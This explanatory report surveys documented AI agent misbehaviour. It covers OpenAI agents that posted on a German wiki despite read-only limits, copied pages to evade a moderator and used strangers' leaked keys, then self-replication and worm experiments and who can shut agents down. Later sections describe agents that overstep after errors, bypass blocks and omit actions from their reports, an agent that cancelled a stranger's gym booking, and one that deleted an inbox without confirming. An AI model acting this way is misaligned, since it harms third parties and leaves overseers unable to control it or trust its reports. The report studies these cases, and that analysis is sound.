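DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective published evidence that AI agents had turned it into a message board. Reuters reported the same day that the agents were OpenAI's.

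The agents were working on timed web-research tasks in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. On 11 May agents made test edits on another wiki, and on 24 May they began posting collections of links on DseWiki. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, largely to share answers that would save one another time. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages and began making backup copies. Apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July, their activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down.

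Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, while eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) cites the researchers' figures of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Some of the posts discussed how to get around the agents' restrictions. The evidence pointing to OpenAI included account names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have chosen, and the fact that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

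It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught them where to look. If agents that found the wiki scored better, later versions of the model could have started out with a tendency to go there. This would be the mechanism that worried Nakano and colleagues, but OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened.

Volunteers soon began searching for other sites as a hobby. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Von Arx said there were credible finds on 23 further sites and added, "We have no idea how much is out there." These numbers are much weaker evidence than the DseWiki data because most of the finds are a handful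 of posts, and Axios notes that volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents collecting access keys that people had carelessly left on public pages. The agents used the keys to fetch crime statistics from an FBI website. The harm was small because the statistics were public and almost anyone could have applied for a key, but the agents had used other people's credentials, which no one had given them. DeGraff also connected the agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single news page at Vanderbilt University. The university's public visitor statistics recorded the requests, including the text of the agents' queries and one person's key.

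OpenAI acknowledged in a statement on 5 September that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full. The company said it had considered this a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, similar to cases it had already published. It had treated the July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI also disputed that the wiki activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

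This distinction has some merit, since anyone could edit the wiki and the agents posted there without breaking into anything. But it probably mattered little to the people who ran the site, who had thousands of pages to delete. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

The delay is harder to defend. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied the claim about its legal team. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, found no US law that required disclosure. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

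By 17 September OpenAI had published a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents, and six new cases. Two of them resemble the wiki. In one, agents used an internal store for software packages to exchange progress reports and requests for help. In the other, agents had instructions to use only files on their own machines. They couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded their own to public websites. Forlini points out that OpenAI can still withhold incidents under the framework.

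OpenAI was running a very large number of agents on related tasks under time pressure, possibly while training them on the results, so other agents with read-only access may not behave this way. A person with one agent has no swarm for it to write to, although it can still read what other people's agents have left behind. But the read-only restriction was set up by a company with a large security staff, and it still failed for weeks, on websites whose owners had no part in the experiment. An individual who sets up read-only access at home has no obvious reason to expect better, and most people who install OpenClaw want an agent that can send things.

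### What the model brings and what the access creates

The agents on DseWiki wrote useful notes, recognised from the missing pages that someone was deleting them, and knew enough about old websites to find ones they could edit. These abilities came from the model, and a chatbot based on the same model could have explained most of this in conversation. Access gave the agents a place where text would remain after a run ended and other agents would read it. A public page can therefore serve as a memory that neither the operator nor the provider controls.

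Test scores also offer a rougher way to separate the model's contribution from the terminal's. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. Both models had a terminal, so the terminal can't explain the improvement. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. The ability to keep a long task on course seems to come mainly from the model, and greshake's Alice lacked it in 2022 despite having a real terminal.

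When the same model is given different access, the gain ranges from almost nothing on a chart to nearly 58 points on Fable 5's PDF requests, though the harness may account for part of that larger gain. Access also lets a model send messages, spend money and delete a stranger's file, which are impossible otherwise. Even a mediocre model can do all three, but it may do them badly, which is a separate danger.

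An agent's access and its model's abilities also grow at different times. An operator usually decides on access once, when he installs the agent and watches what it does for the first few days. The model's abilities grow whenever its developer releases a new version. In OpenClaw, the man on the train can switch to the new model by changing a setting, and all the permissions he chose for the old model will then apply to the new one.

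## Whether such an agent can keep itself running, and who can stop it

An agent running on someone's laptop stops when they shut the laptop down. But if they have also given it a payment card, it could rent a server, install its own software there and keep working with the laptop off, perhaps even after they have tried to stop it. It would be more worrying if the agent also earned the money to pay its own bills and made further copies of itself.

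How hard it is for an agent to copy itself depends on what it has to copy. OpenClaw's code is free, its memory is a folder of text files, and both fit easily on a small server. That copy would still send every request to the provider's model, so the provider could cut it off. A copy that includes the model's parameters, or weights, would work without a provider, but it requires an open-weight model and a much more powerful computer.

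### What the agent would need

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls the full ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent has it if it can make money, use the money to get computing power, install its own weights and software on new machines, and try another approach when one fails. The definition doesn't require the agent to steal its weights from the developer, because weights can also leak.

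To go on without its operator, an agent would also have to keep working for a long time and prevent other people from turning it off. A shell and an internet connection supply part of what it needs:

| Requirement | What a shell and the internet supply | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hosting companies' websites, and commands that set up a rented machine | An account, which may require an identity check |
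| A model | A connection to a provider, or a free download | A valid key for the provider, or hardware that can run the download |
| Money | Places to earn it and ways to send it | Income that covers the bills |
| Persistence | Scheduled jobs that restart the software | Repairs whenever something breaks, for months |
| Avoiding shutdown | Room for copies in several places | Control over accounts that other people can close |

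An operator who connects a payment card and a few accounts fills several of the gaps in the last column himself.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later split off to become METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to new copies of itself. The goals ARC gave the model included gaining power and becoming hard to shut down.

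The researchers first asked the model for plans and judged whether they could work. They then took it through individual steps, such as renting and setting up a server with money from a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran its commands on a real cloud server and gave it the results. When it failed, they sometimes corrected a mistake by hand to see how much further it would get.

OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC, which ran the test, couldn't give the model extra training for the task and never had the released version, which could handle longer contexts. The test became famous because the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

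The episode contributed to a dispute in an online forum about whether the test was reckless. Critics objected that ARC had used cloud servers and unsuspecting contractors when it could have used a computer with no network connection. One compared this with spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether it would cause a pandemic. That critic didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous, but thought GPT-6 might be, and called the test a terrible precedent.

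Defenders of the test replied that an ARC employee had copied every message to the TaskRabbit worker by hand and could have withheld any of them. OpenAI's staff and some of its customers had already been using the model under looser supervision, and OpenAI was about to release it to the public. A member of ARC thought the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release.

The defenders had the better argument about GPT-4, since Auto-GPT appeared within weeks and its users let the same model browse and run code with nobody reading each message. Later events gave more support to the point about precedent. When OpenAI's agents posted to DseWiki in 2026, the company was relying on a technical restriction that failed. Another commenter asked how many prompts ARC had tried, and expected the first escape to involve a malicious person steering the model through many attempts.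 A negative result from a handful of prompts is weak evidence about whether that could happen.

### Twelve tasks and RepliBench

Kinniment and colleagues, many of them from the same ARC team, then ran a more systematic study. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and tested each on twelve tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a file to retraining an open-weight model to handle longer texts. They chose tasks easier than replication, so an agent that could replicate should have passed most or all of them.

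The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a consenting student into giving up a password. It took more than a hundred actions, but it researched someone else with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that such agents were far from able to replicate in the wild, but that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

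They also explained that the threshold matters because, once an AI system can spread outside human control, anyone assessing the risk has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. In 2024 METR developed this into an analysis of "rogue replication", treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In a 2026 study quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months".

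The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover separate steps of replication, such as passing a financial service's identity check or buying computing power. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

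An agent that scores 60% on separate steps would have a much lower chance of completing the whole replication process. If it had to complete four stages in a row and succeeded at each 60% of the time without retrying, it would finish about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of replication, under which a copy must also persist and work in different computing environments, and reports significant obstacles to meeting it.

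### The replication experiments of 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the steps in sequence. Their agents had to break into a server that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and leave a working copy of a model and its harness there. The table shows how often they succeeded, first without the runs in which the model refused the task and then with refusals counted as failures:

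| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model. Opus 4.6's score of 81% therefore measures how well it can set up a different and in most respects weaker model. The Qwen models, however, copied themselves. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada and spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next without human help.

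The targets were easy, with one flaw each and none of the defences a real company would have. The agents also knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think that finding powerful, poorly protected servers on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck. All of these models now have successors, which would probably do better on the same test.

A Toronto-led team tested its agent on a more varied network, where the agent had to work out for itself how to attack each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The team released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average, it gained control of 23 machines and copied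 itself to 20, or 61.8% of the network. Copies on devices too weak to run the model sent their requests to infected machines that could run it.

The team withheld anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect. But the worm had ready-made tools for the copying step, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark points out in his newsletter. He multiplies the success rates of the three stages and gets a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. The worm reached more than 37% of the network, presumably because it had a week to try again.

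The newest results, from October, concern much cheaper equipment. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, tested whether models could spread across household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such a replicator might take days to double its numbers. The tests were simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026)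 adds that they left out some security steps.

There is now strong evidence that agents can copy themselves, at least when defences are weak, but much less evidence that they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and Guan and colleagues designed theirs to do so. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also cite experiments that did produce attempts. In one, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% without those documents.

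In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their own restrictions, as in the Hugging Face breach, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping human control. AI companies have relaxed their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

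### Four parties who could stop an agent

The operator, the provider, the hosting company and the payment service can each interrupt an agent, but not in every set-up:

| | Provider's model, run from a laptop | Provider's model, run from a rented server | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Switches off the laptop | Cancels the server or the model account | Cancels the server | Switches off the computer |
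| Provider | Closes the account | Closes the account | No control | No control |
| Hosting company | Not involved | Switches off the server | Switches off the server | Not involved |
| Payment service | Blocks the next model bill | Blocks the next model and server bills | Blocks the next server bill | Can only block purchases |

The provider has the most effective control, because an agent needs a new output from the model at every step. If the provider closes the account, the agent stops at its next request, and so does every copy that uses the same account. But the provider has to notice a problem first, which is harder if the operator spreads the work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. An agent might also use somebody else's key. OpenAI's agents collected keys for other services from public web pages, and an agent could use a language model key found this way until the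 key's owner or the provider cancelled it.

A hosting company can switch off a machine without understanding what is on it, but it may have little reason to. Many of its customers transfer large models and run them around the clock, so a replicating agent can look like normal use. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and cited a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The hosting company can act only on its own machines, so copies elsewhere would keep running.

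Blocking a card is slower still, since it has no effect until the next bill is due. If the agent pays in cryptocurrency, there may be no card to block. The 2026 experiments didn't test whether a hosting company or payment service would notice a replicating agent, so any estimate of how well these two controls would work is largely guesswork.

### What it costs to do without a provider

If an open-weight model runs on hardware in the operator's home, the operator can switch the agent off, but anyone else would first have to find the computer. Websites can block the agent, and the internet provider can cut its connection, which would isolate it but not stop it. The model's developer can't correct a fault in a copy that has been downloaded, and AISI notes that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and disable any additional monitoring.

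One drawback of this independence is that open models are less capable. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* gives AISI's estimate that open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones in December 2025. That delay offers little protection, because the success rate in the replication test rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. If the gap stays the same, an ability that providers can control today will be available in models on people's own computers within the year.

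The equipment is a larger obstacle for most people. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single data-centre processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. The larger Qwen model needs two processors of a more powerful kind, which rent for $5–8 an hour in total, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. A self-supporting agent would have to earn its own rent before it could pay for a second copy. Qwen3.6-27B is also small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, so an enthusiast could buy one and avoid the rent. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models OpenClaw has offered by default, is too large for such a card by the same rule of thumb.

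An agent that runs on a provider's model can copy its harness and files to a cheap server in minutes, but the provider can stop every copy. An agent that carries its own weights can keep running whatever any company decides, but each copy needs expensive hardware. Running on hacked computers would remove that expense, which is why Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero. The owners of those computers would then have a reason to look for the intruder, but because there would be "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues put it, stopping the agent would mean finding every copy.

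### Agents that escape and agents that nobody switches off

An agent can keep running for months without any of these abilities. Suppose the man on the train moves his agent to a rented server, pays for the server and the model by card, and loses interest. The subscriptions renew until the card expires, so the heartbeat still wakes the agent every half hour, and the agent keeps replying to his dentist. If he also asked it to post on a public forum, it may keep doing that too.

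To the people on that forum, this agent could look exactly like one that had escaped. The difference is whether the operator could stop it. The man can log in and cancel the server within minutes, so anyone who wants the agent gone needs to find him and persuade him to do that. If the agent had escaped, he could cancel everything he pays for and it would still be running somewhere else. An operator might also set up spare accounts and servers so that no company could shut the agent down. That agent would be hard for outsiders to stop, but it wouldn't have escaped, because it would still be doing what its operator had arranged.

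Agents probably keep running through neglect far more often than through escape, since neglect takes only a working payment card and an operator who has stopped paying attention. A neglected agent is also easier to stop, provided that somebody can work out whose it is. A hosting company or a provider would normally have the customer's billing details, but a stranger who receives the agent's messages may have only the name of an account that the agent opened for itself.

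## How harmless requests end in unauthorised actions

An agent left unsupervised for even a short time can do damage. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris left his alone for about ten minutes and returned to find that it had connected to his desktop computer and gone on to update it. By his own account, the agent had also investigated why the update was taking so long and edited the settings that control how the machine starts. Shlegeris was amused enough to let it continue, and afterwards the desktop no longer started.

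A system administrator might run any of those commands on a neglected machine, and the agent had permission to log in, but Shlegeris had only asked for a connection. A request authorises the ordinary steps in carrying it out, and an agent overreaches when it takes a step that the request doesn't reasonably cover. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly outline. That description is too broad, because the man on the train never told his agent which three emails to open, and he would find it useless if he had to. People will disagree about which steps a request covers, and the agent usually has to judge from one sentence.

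### From an obstacle to an action nobody approved

Suppose the man asks his agent for the sales figures on a former colleague's web page, and the page no longer exists. He and the colleague fell out two years ago and haven't spoken since. The agent could report that the page is gone and stop, or it could use a search engine to look for a copy, which the man would probably welcome. If that fails, it might try other addresses on the colleague's site, then read everything else the colleague has published, and then write to the colleague from the man's account to ask for the file.

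Both the goal and the obstacle were harmless. The agent began looking for another route in a sensible way, and each step went only slightly further than the last. Nothing in the harness compares the latest step with the original request. The persistence that helps an agent finish a long job also leads it from the search engine to the email.

Agents can also overreach without meeting an obstacle. Shlegeris's agent, for example, had already reached its goal when it started the update. But overreach in response to obstacles is the best documented pattern, and researchers can test it by putting obstacles in an agent's way.

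### Why training could favour a workaround

Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents, partly on tasks that a program can score automatically, for instance by checking whether a file contains the right answer. Suppose one of these tasks contains an obstacle. An agent that stops and explains the problem scores 0, because the task isn't done. An agent that tries an unapproved workaround succeeds 30% of the time and then scores 1. The developer can subtract a penalty for the workaround, but only when the scoring program notices it:

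```
average score for stopping     = 0
average score for a workaround = 0.3 - (chance of noticing × penalty)
```

If the program detects one workaround in ten, the penalty has to be more than 3 points, three times the reward for completing the task, before stopping becomes the better choice. The developer could instead give half a point for stopping, which would be enough in this example but would also teach the agent to give up on any task it had less than an even chance of finishing.

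These numbers are invented, and AI companies publish too little about their training to replace them with real ones. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell University, suggests from agents' behaviour that developers have optimised them for helpfulness and task completion without constraining how they recover from errors. It also points out that many of the tests developers use to compare agents assume that every task can be completed, so an agent gains nothing on them by recognising that it should stop. Another possible cause is the text that models learn from, which includes many examples of programmers responding to "permission denied" by trying again with administrator rights.

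### Seven simulated errors

Jha and colleagues ran agents in containers, gave them simple requests, and used software to fake ordinary disk or network errors. The agents sometimes had what the team calls an "accidental meltdown", meaning unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error when no attacker is involved. For the web tasks, the team copied the home pages of ten AI researchers into the containers so that the agents wouldn't bombard the real sites, but left the rest of the internet reachable. The agents could send email only through a simulated tool.

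The table's last column gives the share of runs with at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour, excluding a small pilot with Claude.

| Request | Simulated error | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a file on the computer | The file doesn't exist | 80.6% |
| Run a script | A component that the script needs is missing | 10.6% |
| Summarise a file on the computer | The agent's account may not read it | 80.0% |
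| Report one value from a protected file | Reading it takes administrator rights | 89.4% |
| Analyse a data file on a researcher's website | The page doesn't exist | 69.5% |
| Summarise a web page | Part of the page is missing | 14.4% |
| Analyse a data file on the web | The server reports too many requests | 91.7% |

Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5 in one of four harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and HAL Generalist Agent. Smaller sets of runs used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. The pilot added 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The coding agents had full access to the files and the shell, which the team considered typical of how people use such agents.

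To decide what counted as unsafe, the team had language models list everything questionable in the GPT-5 transcripts, then merged and split the resulting categories by hand over several rounds. They ended up with 13 behaviours in five groups:

| Group | What the agent does | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searches, reads or reveals material well outside the task | 4 |
| Misleading reporting | Makes false or unsupported claims about what it did or found | 1 |
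| Unauthorised outreach | Contacts other people, or prepares to | 1 |
| Boundary subversion | Weakens or gets round a security control, or advises the user to | 5 |
| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Tries to open protected material, or reveals private content | 2 |

### What the agents did after an error

Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour, with an average of two in those runs. Every combination of model and harness produced such behaviours. A large share of the runs simulated a missing web page, but this barely affects the overall rate, since the unweighted average of the seven rates in the table is 62%.

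The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Some of the omissions were plans or failed attempts that an agent might reasonably leave out, but the agents also omitted 41% of the behaviours that succeeded.

The same agents rarely behaved harmfully when nothing went wrong. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grading model found two low-severity harmful behaviours, one of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors, a rate roughly 160 times as high. An operator who watches an agent closely for its first few days, while everything works, would learn very little about how it behaves after an error.

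In some transcripts, the agent strayed far from its task. In one, a server kept refusing requests for a data file, reporting that there had been too many. The agent tried other routes to the file and found the site owner's email address in the owner's CV. It emailed the owner an unsolicited request for the data through the simulated tool, then searched the owner's GitHub account until its time ran out. Another agent mistook a search engine's web page for the missing data file, ran statistics on the page's code and reported the meaningless results as findings.

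An agent in the Claude pilot met a network block and at first stopped and wrote down the problem. But it was running in a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches its goal, and the mode prompted it to continue. It bypassed the block, saved working instructions for doing so in its memory files, and found that the data it was looking for had never existed. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. The team didn't test whether later sessions would use them, but an OpenClaw agent keeps similar files, and a workaround saved there could remain after the task ends.

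Better models were not safer overall. Five of the 13 behaviours, all of which take some skill, became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest GPT-5.4 to the largest: searching the computer, searching the web, reading unrelated files, getting round remote restrictions and weakening the security of connections. Instructing GPT-5 to reason for longer didn't reduce meltdowns, and some of the more inventive workarounds became more frequent. Opus 4.8, the newest model in the study, melted down in 53 of its 80 runs. It was more honest than the others, but still left 32% of the behaviours out of its reports. The mode that kept it working raised the number of unsafe behaviours from 39 to 52.

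### How much weight the 64.9% can carry

A language model did the grading. On 260 behaviours, human experts agreed with it about the type 96.5% of the time and about the severity 89.2% of the time. The team had completely rewritten the severity rules after an earlier round of checks. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found a meltdown in 82% of a sample of runs in which the first model had found one. If that rate holds for all such runs, the two models would agree on a meltdown in about 53% of the runs with errors.

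The 64.9% depends more on the definition than on the grading. A behaviour can count as medium severity even if the agent only planned it or something blocked it. In the test with the missing web page, 80 of the 120 runs that combined GPT-5 with Codex contained a false or unsupported claim, which is a serious fault in a report but isn't an unauthorised action. In the test with the protected file, the user had asked for a value from that file, so an agent that used administrator rights to read it arguably did as it was told. The 64.9% is best read as the share of runs in which a careful operator would have objected to something. The share that caused damage was much smaller, and the team's audit of the network traffic found no unauthorised contact with real people.

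Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because they tested only single errors from a fixed list. That is fair for the variety of meltdowns, but it doesn't follow that meltdowns are at least as frequent in daily use. Each of these runs contained an error by design, and nobody has published how often a home agent encounters an error.

### The missing page that involved campus security

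The most serious consequence came in a trial run before the main study, without the copied websites. An agent using GPT-5.2 had to read a text file on a researcher's real website, but the file wasn't there. The agent wrote a script that guessed other addresses on the site, then tried search engines, which temporarily blocked it, and an archive of old web pages. It then found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file in it.

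One of those files was a well-known AI safety test that includes requests for help making a biological weapon. After reading the file, the agent sent these requests to OpenAI with the rest of its context. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, blocked it and notified the person responsible for the bill. The matter escalated to the university's administration and campus security.

No one in this chain had asked for anything dangerous, but OpenAI's systems couldn't easily have detected that, because the account had sent text asking how to make a weapon. The researchers had a transcript and a university's support when they explained what happened. A private individual whose agent did the same while he was at work might first learn of it when his account stopped working, and he would have to reconstruct what happened from logs he may never have opened.

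### The gym booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. ABC News first reported the case on 10 August, describing it as Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Bird gave it instructions over WhatsApp, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, SigmaLive's reprint of a BBC report.

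The user first asked the agent only to book gym classes. Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book weeks or months further ahead than the gym allowed, depending on the account.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he next asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Bruce Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the reply. The agent had found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It wrote, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and said the cancellation had gone through, so Bird was now third.

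Bird then asked the agent to put the other person back. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back", and gave a technical explanation involving the system's authorisation rules. Presumably the system let any member cancel anyone's place but let members join the list only under their own names. Even if the agent had added the person again, they might well have gone to the bottom of the list. Bird had the agent report the flaw to the company that makes the booking software.

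News reports disagree about how much of this Bird asked for. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) stresses that he never asked the agent to remove anyone, and the PBS report makes it sound as if everything followed from his request to book a class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) includes an intermediate step, in which he asked to move up the list, as does a notice from the Australian government's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026). The quoted exchange supports this version. Bird himself raised the subject of getting a higher place, but he put it as a question and said nothing about other customers.

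The agent removed a stranger from the top of the list, which moved Bird up one position but still didn't get him into the class. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the removal happened while the agent was testing whether it could do this, which suggests that it treated a real booking the way a programmer treats test data. A human assistant could have told Bird that moving up was possible only by cancelling other people's places, and asked whether he wanted that.

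The story depends on Bird's own account, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. He runs a company that makes documents with AI, and many readers suspected he was seeking publicity. He deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to speak to the BBC. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to questions.

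Even if his account is not exact, a test shows that such an incident could happen. The security firm Aikido built an imitation gym website with the same two flaws and held ten conversations with an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent went past the booking limit in nine conversations, in five of them after the first message. In two conversations it cancelled another customer's reservation, although the testers never told it to exploit a flaw. With only ten conversations, the true rate of such cancellations could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

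Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the incident "pretty fun" and told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject such behaviour. But Bird was using Opus 4.6, which Anthropic, one of those laboratories, had released about two or three months earlier. Anthropic had warned before the release that the model could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking first. Aikido tested the model with extended reasoning turned off and expected more refusals with it on. That is plausible when the victim is obvious, although longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5 in the Cornell tests, where the agents were mostly looking for files.

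### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave her agent a more careful instruction than Bird's. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to suggest what to delete or archive from her overflowing inbox, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026). She also told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email at high speed. A screenshot reproduced by Willison includes a command the agent had labelled "Nuclear option", for trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked the agent from her phone what was going on, but couldn't stop it from there and had to run to the Mac Mini it was using.

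The instruction to confirm was only text, so it couldn't block a command. A full inbox also makes the conversation very long, and OpenClaw may have lost the instruction when it summarised the conversation, before the deletions started. Her messages from the phone were only text too. She stopped the deletions by getting to the computer, which the man on the train could not have done.

Mail programs generally keep trashed messages for some weeks, so an owner who notices in time can often restore them. A shell command that deletes files usually bypasses the trash. Jha and colleagues mention two accounts of worse losses, both posted online by the people affected. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire database when no changes were allowed, and in April 2026 another agent destroyed a company's live data.

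### Whether these are just software faults

One could object that little of this is new, since the gym's software was already flawed. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI hadn't created the vulnerability and had only found it faster than a human would. The flaw was also common. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put this kind of missing check at the top of its 2023 list for the interfaces through which programs use a service. If the developer fixes it, neither a malicious customer nor any AI agent can cancel a stranger's booking.

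That is a good reason to repair booking systems, and repairing them is probably the quickest way to prevent this particular harm. But the flaw had done Bird's fellow customers no known harm until his agent found it. Gym members don't normally examine the booking software, so a careless developer could get away with flaws in it, but an agent may examine it just to book someone a morning class. Schneier concludes that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability there is. Aikido's results are less absolute, since the agent exploited the worse flaw in only two conversations out of ten, but at that rate the flaw won't stay harmless for long on a busy site. There will also be more vulnerable sites. One of Schneier's readers described a friend with no background in software who is building his own website to rent out a holiday home.

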